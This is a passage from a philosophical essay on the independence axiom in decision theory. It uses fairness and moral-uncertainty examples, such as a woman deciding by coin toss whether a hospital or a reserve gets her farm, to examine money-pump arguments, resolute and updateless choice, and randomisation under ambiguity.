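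*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) gives an example with the same structure, in which one person decides how much money he and someone else receive. He likes $8 for himself and $5 for the other person at least as much as $7 each. Now suppose a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, he gets $1,000 and the other person gets nothing, and he decides only what happens on tails. He may then strictly prefer $7 each on tails, because the other person does so badly on heads. Independence forbids this. Fudenberg and Levine show that five leading economic models of concern for fairness also rule it out if they are extended to lotteries by taking expected utilities.

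### Redescribing the outcomes

A standard reply to Diamond is that the description of the outcomes leaves something out. Bradley and Stefánsson associate this reply with the philosopher John Broome's book *Weighing goods* (1991). If the toss is better because it is fair, "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" and "the daughter gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. The mother can give the first a utility of 10.1 and the second a utility of 10, and do the same for her son. The toss then has an expected utility of 10.1, and each outright gift has 10. She can prefer the toss and still maximise expected utility, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two outright gifts.

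The reply has some force, since people do distinguish between getting money honestly and dishonestly, and nobody thinks this makes them irrational. But if any difference can go into an outcome, independence no longer rules anything out. For any ranking of lotteries represented by a utility function V, however strange, we can include in the description of each outcome the lottery that produced it, and give every outcome of lottery L the utility V(L). The expected utility of L is then V(L), so the agent maximises expected utility whatever it prefers. The Allais choices, the mother's toss and a liking for lotteries with an odd number of prizes all become consistent with independence.

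Including the fair toss in the description of an outcome also creates a technical difficulty. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries that yield one outcome for certain. If "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is an outcome, the mother has to rank a lottery in which this happens with probability 1. But in that lottery her son has no chance of getting the treat, so the toss isn't fair.

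One can try to limit redescription to differences that give someone a reason to care. Fairness to a child seems to qualify, so the mother can keep independence. This is harder for the woman with the farm. If human welfare is what matters, the hospital is no better because it got the land by a coin toss, and the same is true of the reserve if wild nature is what matters. Neither value gives her a reason to care how the land was allocated, so to redescribe the outcomes she would need a third value that made the toss itself matter.

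A simpler redescription of Alice and Bob's outcomes adds only whether Bob got the job offer. Their joint utility function could then be Bob's if he gets the offer and Alice's if he doesn't. They would move to California with an offer and to Atlanta without one, as they planned, and still satisfy independence.

This matches the choice they make when the chance of an offer is 80%, but not the choices they would make at other probabilities. If the chance were only 10%, the product would be 0.133 with Atlanta as the fallback and 0.160 with Boston, so they would plan to move to Boston. The two cases differ only in how likely the offer had been, since it fails to come in both. A utility function that depends only on whether the offer came must therefore rank the cities the same way both times. To rank them differently, it has to depend on the earlier chance, which again makes the lottery part of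 the outcome.

### Whether a couple has preferences

Another objection is that the couple has no preferences of its own, only a procedure for settling disagreements between Alice and Bob. A procedure can be sensible even if it lacks the properties we expect of preferences. According to Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum has all those properties. On this view, the example is not evidence against independence, which is an axiom about preferences.

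Garrabrant answers by asking why Bob should be capable of having preferences if the couple is not. The product rule gives the couple a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries, so the critic can't object that they have no ranking. If the critic objects only that the ranking violates independence, the objection assumes what is in dispute. A better objection is that the ranking serves to reach a compromise, since neither Bob nor Alice wants to toss a coin between the cities. The toss is like the lottery between the paperclip and staple AIs, whereas the woman with the farm has nobody to compromise with. The couple's example therefore supports her only if the couple is an agent with preferences of its own.

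### Compensation

The couple may also have a better option than either plan. Suppose Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one, perhaps by doing more of the housework. Their plan with Atlanta as the fallback gives Bob 0.84 and Alice 0.30. If they choose Boston as the fallback instead, and Bob transfers 0.06 in expectation, both are better off, with 0.86 for Bob and 0.31 for Alice. They can also improve on the toss between the cities, which gives Bob 0.5 and Alice 0.3125. If they move to Boston and Bob transfers 0.08, he has 0.52 and she has 0.33.

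Garrabrant accepts that if the couple can make transfers at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities and compensate whoever loses out. He chose a large decision so that compensation would not obviously be possible. The example therefore works only where compensation is difficult or impossible. Some choices meet this condition, such as who receives a scarce kidney, since a patient who dies without one cannot be compensated.

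The woman should check whether she can do something similar. If she also has savings, she might leave the farm to the hospital and the money to a conservation fund. This could serve both values better than a coin toss would. The case for tossing a coin is strongest when the farm is her only asset.

### How strong the preference is

Bradley and Stefánsson describe a case in which the planner can either give the good to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, with the winner receiving slightly less of it. They argue that someone who wants to spread chances more equally will still choose the toss if the loss is small enough. She would then prefer the toss even though the winner benefits less, so her choice could not be explained as merely breaking a tie, which independence allows.

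For Alice and Bob, the preference for the toss is weak. The toss's product of 0.156 is only about 4% higher than Boston's 0.15, so a loss of a little over 2% in both of their expected utilities would cancel its benefit. The preference is stronger for the woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Under the geometric rule, her best lottery scores 0.61 and the outright gift to the hospital scores 0.53, so she would accept a loss of up to 14% under both values to keep the lottery, which is far too much for the preference to be only a tie-breaker.

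There is also behavioural evidence that people care about equal chances. Fudenberg and Levine point to the use of lotteries in conscription. In a laboratory experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018), the most common choice before the uncertainty was resolved was the option that gave people equal chances. The wish to equalise chances between people is therefore neither rare nor negligible. But this evidence concerns the treatment of other people, and someone could share the wish without ever tossing a coin over her own values.

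### Whether a value hypothesis can have a claim

Whichever way the coin lands, an actual patient goes without the kidney. He needed it as much as the other patient did, and he can reasonably ask why the other one got it. A planner who tossed a coin can answer that both patients had the same chance.

A value hypothesis isn't in this position. If human welfare is what matters and the hospital gets the farm, wild nature loses nothing that matters. If the reserve gets the farm instead, the people who might have used the hospital lose something of value, but the hypothesis doesn't.

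In a variation on the kidney case, the planner has two patient files and knows that one belongs to a real patient and the other is a clerical error. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the first file is the real one, and she has to send the kidney to one of the two addresses without checking. Sending it to the first address gives the patient a 60% chance of getting it, while tossing a coin lowers that chance to 50%. Fairness gives her no reason to toss, because nobody is competing with the real patient. Value hypotheses are more like the two files than like two real patients, since at most one of them is correct.

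People also care about how one person's result compares with another's, and this concern has no obvious counterpart among values. Fudenberg and Levine consider two coin tosses. In the first, two people each get a dollar on heads and nothing on tails. In the second, one person gets a dollar on heads and the other gets a dollar on tails. Each person has a half chance of a dollar in both tosses, but many people might prefer the first because it never leaves one person with less than the other. The woman could face a similar choice between a toss that serves both of her values or neither and a toss that serves exactly one. If only one value is correct, both tosses give it an even chance of being served, and she has no reason to care whether the incorrect one is served too.

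The analogy is better when an agent's values conflict but she isn't in doubt about them. Someone who wants both to live by the sea and to live near her family may be sure that each desire is really hers. Neither will turn out to be a mistake, so if she always acts on one, she frustrates the other for as long as she has it. Garrabrant's extension of the couple's fairness to a single person is most plausible in such cases. Even so, the same person is disappointed about one desire and pleased about the other, whereas Alice and Bob are two different people.

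### Fairness and hedging

Uncertainty can give an agent a different reason to toss a coin, one that requires no claims. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You win a prize if you guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. If z of the balls are black, guessing black wins with chance z/10 and guessing red with chance (10 − z)/10. If you let a fair coin choose the colour, your chance of winning is

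½ × z/10 + ½ × (10 − z)/10 = ½,

whatever z is. Someone who prefers known chances to unknown ones will want to toss the coin. This is a simple form of a thought experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. The coin works as a hedge, because it makes your chance of winning the same for every possible urn.

Bradley and Stefánsson explain the preferences in both Diamond's and Ellsberg's cases by a single hypothesis, that a half chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. The agent strictly prefers a toss because it spreads chances evenly, across people in Diamond's case and across the ways the world might be in Ellsberg's.

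The cases differ in what would remove the preference for tossing a coin. If the gambler learned that eight of the ten balls were black, the gambler would guess black without tossing. The mother, by contrast, already knows everything relevant about her children and the treat, and she still wants to toss. The woman with the farm is like the gambler. If she became certain that wild nature was what mattered, she would give the farm to the reserve and see nothing unfair in it.

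Her best reason for tossing the coin is therefore that it guarantees an even chance of serving the correct value, whichever it is. The strength of this reason depends on her credences. If she has no idea how likely each value is to be correct, she is like the gambler who knows nothing about the urn, and the guarantee may be worth having. The maximin rule suits such an agent because it doesn't use credences. But if she has a settled credence of 0.6 in human welfare, tossing the coin seems worse than giving to the hospital outright, which is more likely to serve the correct value.

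The geometric rule can recommend a lottery even when the credences are settled, so hedging against unknown credences can't explain the rule. To defend that lottery, the woman has to be averse to inequality between hypotheses, as the planner is to inequality between people.

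## Sequential-choice arguments: can an agent that prefers mixing be exploited?

A mother who has tossed a coin for the treat can refuse her son a second toss, because it would give him more than an equal chance. The woman with the farm can't give this answer so easily, since her values have no claims against each other. Suppose her credences are 0.6 and 0.4 and she follows the geometric rule. She tosses a weighted coin that gives the hospital (A) a 65% chance, and the hospital wins. Giving to the hospital outright now scores 0.53, but a fresh toss would score 0.61, so if she considers only the options in front of her, she should toss again.

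She would even give up some of the land to toss again. Suppose the utility of any gift is proportional to the amount of land under both values. She would then give up to about 14% of the land for another toss, or up to about 38% if the reserve (B) had won. After the second toss she again has an outright gift, so the same offer is as attractive as before. If each extra toss takes 10% of her remaining land, seven leave her with less than half of what she started with, while the hospital's chance of getting the land is still 65%.

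This is a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The woman already had the 65% lottery she keeps buying back before the first coin landed. Under the linear rule, she would have refused to pay for any toss.

The online post *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that in these arguments the agent chooses as if each choice were her last. The woman has done so up to now. Suppose instead she knows that she will get exactly ten offers. She can predict that she will accept the tenth, whatever she has by then. An earlier toss would cost an extra fee without changing the final odds, so she refuses the first nine offers. Foresight limits her loss to one fee, but she still pays it for a lottery that was free at the start.

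### Hammond's result

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 why agents that violate independence run into this kind of trouble. As *On The Independence Axiom* presents his result, it has two premises:

1. Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plan that it judged best in advance.
2. Separability in decision trees: a choice at a later point depends only on what can still happen from there. Hammond calls this consequentialism, in a sense unrelated to the ethical theory.

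Separability and dynamic consistency together imply independence. For the main step, suppose an agent strictly prefers lottery L to lottery M when nothing else is at stake. Suppose also that it will face this choice only with probability p, and will otherwise receive N. If it reaches the choice, N can no longer happen, so by separability it picks L. By dynamic consistency, picking L must also have been the best plan beforehand. So pL + (1−p)N is at least as good as pM + (1−p)N, whatever N is.

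The woman's preferences don't fit this pattern. Before the coin lands, her best plan is to accept the result, but afterwards she would rather toss again. She gives up dynamic consistency if she tosses again, and separability if she keeps the result even though she would toss if she considered the choice afresh. If she instead predicts her later choice and plans around it, she keeps separability and carries out her plans, but they aren't the plans she would most like to carry out, so she also fails to satisfy the first premise.

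### Four agents with the same offers

Suppose the woman is about to make her free toss. Her lawyer offers to make the result final in exchange for 5% of the land. If she declines, then once the coin lands he will offer her one more toss for 10% of the land. Her response depends on how she deals with her later choices.

A naive agent picks the best plan at each point and doesn't ask whether it will follow the plan. The naive woman declines the contract, intending to accept the result of the first toss, and then pays for another toss whichever side comes up.

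A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually follow. The sophisticated woman knows that she would pay 10% for another toss, so she pays 5% to prevent it. For the same reason, she might pay not to see the coin until it is too late to toss again.

A resolute agent chooses the best overall plan and carries it out, even at points where deciding afresh would lead to a different choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. The resolute woman declines the contract, tosses once and accepts the result.

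A history-dependent agent, the kind Machina defended in 1989, also accepts the result, but it isn't tempted to toss again. Its preferences after the toss still take account of the risks it ran. If the hospital has won, the woman compares two complete lotteries, each of which still includes the 35% chance that the reserve would have won outright. Keeping the result gives the original lottery, which scores 0.61, while tossing again for a 10% fee gives one that scores 0.54. If the reserve has won, the scores are 0.61 and 0.56.

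| | Pays 5% for a final result | Pays 10% to toss again | Expected utility under value 1 | Expected utility under value 2 | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | Yes | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | No | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Resolute | No | No | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| History-dependent | No | No | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

All four give the hospital a 65% chance in the end, and only the last two do so for free.

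### Foresight is not enough

*On The Independence Axiom* originally held that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley corrected this in a comment. On the usual definition, an agent falls for a money pump if it pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. The sophisticated woman does this when she pays 5% for a result she could have accepted without paying. The post now includes a note accepting the correction and concluding that only the resolute chooser is safe.

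Another commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* tried to show that a sophisticated chooser could lose everything through a long series of such offers. But the scheme works only if each new offer surprises the agent, and an agent that is wrong about its future every time can lose money whatever its preferences are. The commenter withdrew the claim that the loss has no limit.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a general version of the pump in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Suppose an agent prefers L to M, but prefers pM + (1−p)N to pL + (1−p)N. It starts with pM + (1−p)N and knows that it will face the following offers.

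1. It can exchange its lottery for a slightly worse version of the same lottery, in which every outcome comes with a small loss.
2. If it declines, a chance event decides whether it gets M, with probability p, or N. If it gets M, it can exchange M for L.

The agent would accept the second offer, because it prefers L to M. Declining the first offer therefore leads to pL + (1−p)N. The agent likes this less than pM + (1−p)N and, if the loss is small enough, less than the slightly worse version too. So it accepts the first offer. Whatever the outcome of the chance event, it does worse than if it had declined both offers.

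The woman fits this description if L is a fresh toss, M is the hospital outright and N is the reserve outright. Suppose she is offered a free second toss only if the hospital wins the first. She would accept, which would reduce the hospital's overall chance from 65% to 42% and the score from 0.61 to 0.58. She would therefore give up as much as 4.5% of the land in advance to avoid the offer.

Gustafsson's argument assumes separability and backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and then each earlier one. It also assumes that a rational agent that knows what it faces doesn't pay for what it could keep for free, and that some loss is always small enough not to reverse a strict preference. It doesn't require complete or transitive preferences, which Gustafsson needs, along with further principles, only to establish the stronger forms of independence. The weakest form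 rules out the woman's preferences, and those of any agent that has a single favourite mixture of two options and prefers it to either option. Replacing A in the favourite mixture with the mixture itself changes the odds, so the agent likes the result less, even though it prefers the mixture to A.

Some philosophers doubt backward induction because it seems to assume that agents will trust their own rationality even at points they could reach only by acting irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this assumption in a pump for agents with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's pump for independence also uses backward induction only at points the agent can reach without choosing irrationally.

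The woman can more easily resist another of Gustafsson's premises, that if a set of preferences forces an agent into irrational behaviour in one possible situation, the preferences are irrational in every situation. Someone who will make one large gift in her life and never meet such a lawyer loses no land. Gustafsson can answer that the lawyer only reveals an existing conflict between what she wants before the toss and what she wants after it. This seems right to me, but it makes exploitation only evidence of the conflict, so the argument then has to show that the conflict itself is irrational.

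### The case against resolute choice

The resolute woman gets the lottery she wanted and pays nothing. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this does not solve the problem. He finds six accounts in the literature of how resolute choice is supposed to work and rejects them all.

On one account, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so the woman no longer wants a second toss. But this hardly defends her original preferences, since she avoids exploitation only by abandoning them. On another account, adopting a plan makes her unable to deviate from it. Gustafsson replies that people can usually break their plans, and that if she can bind herself, doing so is an additional option, which may have a price. The lawyer's 5% contract is such an option. On a third account, she has a second-order preference for being steadfast, but anything she cares about should already be part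 of her ordinary preferences.

She might also follow her plan unless she prefers to deviate. This doesn't help her, because she does prefer to toss again. It is more useful to agents with incomplete preferences, because they often have no preference either way. Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that giving up completeness causes less trouble over a sequence of choices than giving up independence.

The two remaining accounts are harder to dismiss. The woman could act against her preference after the toss. Gustafsson considers this irrational. She had a good reason to adopt the plan, because it beat the other plans. But after the toss, the only alternative to keeping the result is a new toss, which she prefers, so her earlier reason no longer supports keeping the result.

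Or she could care about how she arrived at an outcome, so that "the hospital gets the farm after a single toss" differs from "the hospital gets the farm after a second toss". Gustafsson admits that the money pump may then be impossible, because she might not have the preferences it relies on. He objects that it is unreasonable to care about how an outcome came about. In his view, merely having adopted a plan gives her no reason to stick to it, and an opportunity she has already lost is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this objection goes beyond a purely formal decision theory, which would not restrict what an agent may care about.

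According to one reply in the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*, an agent can have constant preferences about its whole course of action, in which case it neither acts against its preferences nor revises them. This is essentially the history-dependent position, and it is consistent. Machina's agent cares about risks it has actually run, not about plans for their own sake. The mother has a good reason to care about these risks, since the child who lost really did have a chance.

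The woman needs a similar reason to count the reserve's 35% chance after the reserve has lost. She tossed the coin to give each value a reasonable expected utility. If only expected utility from now on matters, she should toss again, and then again. If the earlier expected utility still matters, she has to explain why, because it no longer makes any difference to people or to wild nature. Gustafsson's objection is therefore stronger against her than against the mother.

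A resolute agent also has to decide how much of its life the plan covers. Suppose the woman will give away a hundred farms, and the utilities add up. She can give 65 to hospitals and 35 to reserves, which serves both values as well as a hundred weighted coin tosses would in expectation, but without the risk. So the more of her life the plan covers, the less often she has a reason to toss a coin. Each gift also changes the totals so little that she can treat the weights on the two values as fixed, as an expected utility maximiser would. *On The Independence Axiom* reports a related result by Stuart Armstrong from 2009. Even without independence, an agent that faces many independent gambles of limited variance, whose payoffs add up, comes to behave much like an expected utility maximiser.

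### When every value expects less

An agent that prefers mixing can harm its own values even when no one exploits it for profit, as an argument about the distribution of well-being shows. Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Ex ante prioritarianism adds up a concave function of each person's expected well-being. The geometric rule with equal credences has the same form, with the logarithm as the concave function.

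This view satisfies ex ante Pareto in a single choice, but *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson 2021) shows that it violates the corresponding principle for a sequence of choices. Gustafsson's case has two people, Alice and Bob, but it works equally well with two values.

Suppose the woman has equal credences, and a fair coin decides which of two donors will help her develop the farm. On heads, the donor offers a large hospital with a small wood (utility 0.8 under value 1 and 0.3 under value 2). On tails, the donor offers a large reserve with a small clinic (utility 0.3 under value 1 and 0.8 under value 2). In either case, she can turn the donor down and build a park that has utility 0.5 under both values.

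She chooses after the coin has landed, so there is no risk left. The product of the utilities is 0.25 for the park and 0.24 for either donor's project, so she chooses the park however the coin lands, and its utility is 0.5 on each value. Before the coin lands, a plan to accept the donor's project either way has a higher expected utility on each value, ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.55, but she won't follow it.

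Foresight can't help her here, because each choice is the last one and involves no uncertainty. Gustafsson proves that every strictly concave function leads to such a case if the agent's choices are separable. The linear rule avoids the problem. With equal credences, it scores either donor's project at 0.55 and the park at 0.5, so the woman accepts the project each time.

This is a serious problem for a defender of the geometric rule, because her reply to Harsanyi relied on keeping ex ante Pareto. Over a sequence of choices, she can keep it only if she also gives up separability.

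The agent might object that the better plan isn't available to her, because she knows she won't carry it out. Gustafsson answers that the rule she follows is the only reason she won't, and that rule is what we are assessing.

A resolute version of the rule recommends accepting both projects, because it evaluates plans from before the toss. But it needs a privileged point from which to calculate expectations, and Gustafsson considers any such point arbitrary. The first point in a decision tree depends only on how much of the past we chose to include. If we use the agent's own first choice instead, and Alice makes one of the two decisions while Bob makes the other, they will calculate expectations from different points. The beginning of time is also unsuitable, since people who might never have existed may have had no well-defined expectations then.

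Some of these problems are less troubling for the woman. She makes both decisions herself, and there is no question of whether her two hypotheses will come into existence. But her credences have changed over her life, and she had none at the beginning of time. She would have to say which of her past credences she should still act on, and why she shouldn't replace them after later moral reflection.

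Gustafsson's other objection is that resoluteness defeats the purpose of the geometric rule. If the coin lands heads, the resolute woman accepts a project that value 2 rates at 0.3, although she could have the park, which both values rate at 0.5. She adopted the rule because she didn't want to neglect either value, yet after seeing the coin land heads, she chooses the more lopsided option because of what she would have done on tails.

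### Updateless choice

An updateless agent chooses the best overall policy, which specifies what to do in every situation it might meet, and then follows it. Its observations determine which part of the policy applies, but it still cares about the situations it now knows did not occur. The idea grew partly out of doubts about independence that Wei Dai raised in a 2009 post, *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*.

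Dai's post concerns indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. In his example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You don't know which vaccine works, and you want at least one of you to be immune. You should press C, because your copy will press the same button as you, and only C gives the two of you different vaccines.

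From your point of view, C is a toss between A and B, and you prefer it to both. The usual defence of independence doesn't apply, because it assumes that only one side of the coin comes up. Here both sides come up, one in each room, and whether vaccine A is good for you depends on what your copy gets. If you describe the outcomes as what happens to both of you, your preference no longer violates independence, but then the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

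Dai accepts independence for ordinary uncertainty about the state of the world, where only one possible world is actual. In the comments on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Vladimir Nesov replied that the problem extends to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with each other. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents will exist, and each could produce either one unit of what it values or two units of what the other values. Each agent's expected gain is half a unit if both would produce what they value themselves, and a full unit if both would produce what the other values. Nesov concluded that an agent should choose a whole strategy and then play its part in it. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that once the coin has landed, nothing an agent gives up can benefit a world that doesn't exist.

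In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant claims that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that after an observation, the agent stops caring about the worlds in which the observation went differently. Hammond's separability premise is a clear example. Garrabrant's married couple reject it. If Bob's job offer fell through, they would refuse to pay even a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, because they still care about the worlds in which he got the job.

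The updateless approach leads the woman to the same choices as resolute choice. She tosses once and accepts the result. Unlike resolute choice, it doesn't require her to have made a plan, because she can ask which policy she would have chosen if she had thought about the matter beforehand. She also doesn't have to act against her preferences, because after the toss they still take both outcomes into account. This answers Gustafsson's charge that resolute agents act against their own preferences, but not his question about why the outcome that didn't occur should still matter. The approach also requires a starting point from which to judge policies, so the difficulty about which credences to use remains.

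Being updateless doesn't by itself require an agent to violate independence. As one commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* points out, an agent can rank whole policies by their expected utility. With an ordinary coin, such an agent makes the same choices whether or not it updates, because the side that didn't come up contributes the same amount to every policy still open to it. An updateless approach doesn't give an agent a reason to violate independence, but if the agent already has one, the approach protects it from exploitation.

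Benja Fallenstein's *Why You Must Maximize Expected Utility* (2012), which *On The Independence Axiom* also discusses, defends independence even for an agent that chooses among complete plans. Fallenstein argues that an agent should already think better of an action if one result of an experiment would make it look better and the other would make it look no worse. In this case, the experiment is the coin toss. To the woman who takes a fresh look, giving up land for a second toss looks better than keeping the first result, whether the hospital or the reserve wins. She should therefore favour giving up the land before the first toss, but at that point she would lose the land and gain nothing.

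*On The Independence Axiom* replies that Fallenstein's agent, unlike a real one, stands outside time and surveys all possible histories at once. This is an odd reply from a defender of updateless choice, because an updateless agent judges policies in the same way. A better answer for the updateless woman is that a second toss never looks better to her, since she judges it together with what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. But she can say this only if she has already rejected separability, so her disagreement with Fallenstein is again about that premise.

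### Maximising the growth of wealth

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) uses ergodicity economics to give a practical example of an agent that violates independence without being exploitable. Under this approach, developed by Ole Peters and his collaborators, an agent maximises the growth rate of its wealth over time instead of its expected wealth. The post argues that such an agent is resolute by nature, because it evaluates a whole series of bets and then carries out the best strategy.

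This differs from maximising expected wealth. Suppose a fair coin adds 50% to whatever you stake or takes away 40% of it. Staking everything raises your expected wealth by 5% per round. But one win and one loss multiply your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so if you keep playing, you will almost certainly lose nearly all of it. Your wealth grows fastest if you stake a quarter of it each time. A win then multiplies it by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so one of each leaves you with about 1.3% more.

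Several commenters objected that this is still expected utility maximization. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth also stakes a quarter, and it satisfies independence. Independence is a condition on how the agent ranks final outcomes, and that ranking stays the same even when different bets change its strategy.

The post's author replied that the two agents differ when gains and losses are fixed sums instead of shares of wealth. An agent following ergodicity economics then maximises expected wealth. With $100, it would accept an even chance of winning $60 or losing $50, which an agent with logarithmic utility would refuse. The objector answered that the two agents nearly agree on small bets, where the logarithm is almost linear, and that on large ones the logarithmic agent does more to protect its long-run growth from ruin.

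The author also claimed that the rule can rank two gambles differently depending on whether a common third component involves fixed sums or shares of wealth. If so, the rule violates independence, and the agent faces Hammond's problem like any other agent that violates it. Once the third component can no longer happen, the agent may prefer the other gamble if it re-evaluates, and it avoids exploitation only by refusing to do so. As another commenter pointed out, the post gives no example in which a growth-maximising agent sticks to its plan when a fresh evaluation would favour abandoning it. Agents that satisfy independence also stick to their plans, so sticking to a plan isn't enough to make an agent resolute in McClennen's sense.

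The post is right that independence isn't necessary for avoiding money pumps, since an agent that gives up separability can also avoid them. But the post's growth-maximising agent gives no further support to the woman's preference for mixing. That agent maximises expected log wealth when wealth compounds and expected wealth when sums are fixed. Both quantities are linear in the probabilities, so the agent has no reason in either setting to pay for a coin toss between two equally good options.

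## When the coin is tossed and when the value question is settled

The resolute woman gets her mixture without paying for it because she still judges it as she did before the toss. But even before the toss, there are two ways to value it, and they give different answers for an agent that follows the maximin rule. Suppose the hospital gets the farm on heads and the reserve gets it on tails.

| | Value 1 is correct | Value 2 is correct | Lower of the two |
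|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: hospital | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tails: reserve | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average over the coin | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

If she averages down each column and then takes the lower average, the toss is worth 0.6. If she takes the lower number in each row and then averages, it is worth 0.2, the same as either gift. The first method assesses the mixture as a whole, so a good result on one side of the coin makes up for a bad one on the other, whereas the second assesses each side separately and doesn't allow this.

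The order doesn't affect the linear rule, because a weighted average of averages is the same whichever average is taken first, but it does affect the geometric rule. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the fair toss scores 0.60 when assessed as a whole, but the two gifts' scores average only 0.45. An average can't exceed the larger of two numbers, so an agent that assesses each side of the coin separately never strictly prefers a toss to the higher-scoring gift.

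One can defend either method with the idea that an option is better if it is better whatever happens. Suppose the maximin agent could also build a park that has utility 0.5 under both values. Whichever value is correct, the toss has an expected utility of 0.6, which is higher than the park's 0.5. But whichever way the coin lands, she would rather have the park, since the gift she gets is worth only 0.2 to her. The second comparison uses Bradley's State Dominance, with the two sides of the coin as the states.

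### Learning the answer before the gift, after it or never

If the woman learns which value is correct before she gives the farm away, she has nothing to hedge against. She gives it to the hospital or the reserve, whichever is right, and gets a utility of 1. Tossing a fair coin instead would lower her expected utility to 0.6.

If she learns the answer only after making a gift she can't take back, the toss can't protect her from finding out that she chose wrongly. With or without it, she ends up with 1 or 0.2. The toss still hedges against mistaken credences, because it keeps her chance of being right at one half. If she wants to avoid the 0.2, she needs an option like the park.

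The coin could also be tossed after the value question is settled. Suppose she instructs her executor to toss it in ten years, and the answer becomes known after five. For the next five years, the farm has an expected utility of 0.6 under the value everyone now knows is correct. Here it is natural to assess the toss as a whole, because no doubt about values remains when the coin lands. But anyone who could still change the will would cancel the toss and follow the answer.

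There may be a correct answer even if she never learns it. A fair toss then has the same even chance of serving the correct value, but she can't defend the toss as a way to avoid later regret, because nobody will ever know which value was correct. If there is no correct answer, the guarantee of an even chance is meaningless. She has two concerns, and the toss leaves one of them badly served for good. Assessing each side separately is then more plausible, since no later discovery will show that the 0.2 didn't matter.

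### The same dispute about unknown probabilities

Economists have argued about the order of assessment for ambiguous bets, which are bets on events with unknown probabilities. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa started the argument in 1961 with the coin toss that gives an even chance of winning, no matter what mix of red and black balls is in Ellsberg's urn. He concluded that nobody has a good reason to prefer a bet on an urn known to be half red and half black.

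Saito (2015), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, treats the order of assessment as a matter of the agent's own belief. His formula gives weight δ to the value of the toss as a whole and weight 1 − δ to the average of its separate results. For the maximin agent with the farm, the fair toss is worth

0.6δ + 0.2(1 − δ) = 0.2 + 0.4δ.

Raiffa's argument assumes that δ is 1. If δ is 0, the toss is worth no more than a gift. With the park available at 0.5, she would toss the coin only if δ were above 0.75.

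An agent may toss a coin in its head, where nobody can observe it, so Saito infers δ from the agent's preferences between sets of options. The hospital alone is worth 0.2 to the woman, and a choice between the hospital and the reserve is worth 0.2 + 0.4δ. The more she would give up to keep both options open, the higher her δ.

Saito raises two further problems for Raiffa. In Ellsberg's original questions, the bettor compares a bet on a given colour in one urn with a bet on the same colour in the other, so the bettor has no choice of colour to leave to a coin. Raiffa also assumes that the bettor will abide by the toss, but someone who slightly prefers red may not be able to bet on black when the toss selects it.

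Whether a model allows an agent to prefer tossing a coin can depend on how it represents the coin. In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, an option assigns a lottery to every state of the world, so the coin is part of what the agent receives once the state is known. In Savage's framework, the result of the toss is part of the state. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, consider agents whose degrees of belief need not add up to 1, as when someone gives red and black 0.4 each. These agents may strictly prefer to randomise in Anscombe and Aumann's framework but not in Savage's. A modeller who adopts Anscombe and Aumann's framework for convenience therefore also makes an assumption about whether such a preference is possible.

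Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference with a single bet. It pays $10 if the coin lands heads and the ball is red, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is black. If the ball is drawn first, the bettor then faces an even chance whatever its colour, as in a bet on the coin. If the coin is tossed first, she then faces a bet on one colour at unknown odds, as in a bet on the urn. Monet and Vergopoulos find both orders plausible and note that many real problems don't specify the order.

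A coin toss can also hedge against only part of the agent's uncertainty. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang 2020) models an agent who believes that nature chose a set of possible probabilities before she moved and will choose one probability from that set afterwards. The toss hedges only against the first choice. Suppose nature has already fixed whether the probability of value 1 is in the lower or the upper half of the range from 0 to 1, but not where in that half. In the lower half, the hospital could be worth as little as 0.2 and the reserve as little as 0.6, which average 0.4. In the upper half, the two numbers are swapped and the average is the same. The toss is therefore worth 0.4, while each outright gift is still worth 0.2.

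Akita and Nakamura (2025) argue in *Randomization and ambiguity perception* that a toss made before the state is known can be worse than either option. In their example, someone who knows little about the weather abroad can bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing. If she tosses a coin to choose the bet, she has to think about both cities, and afterwards she still holds a bet at unknown odds. In their model, she adopts the most favourable view she can of the probabilities, which may take mental effort, and then assumes the worst within that view. With a toss, she has to use one view for both bets.

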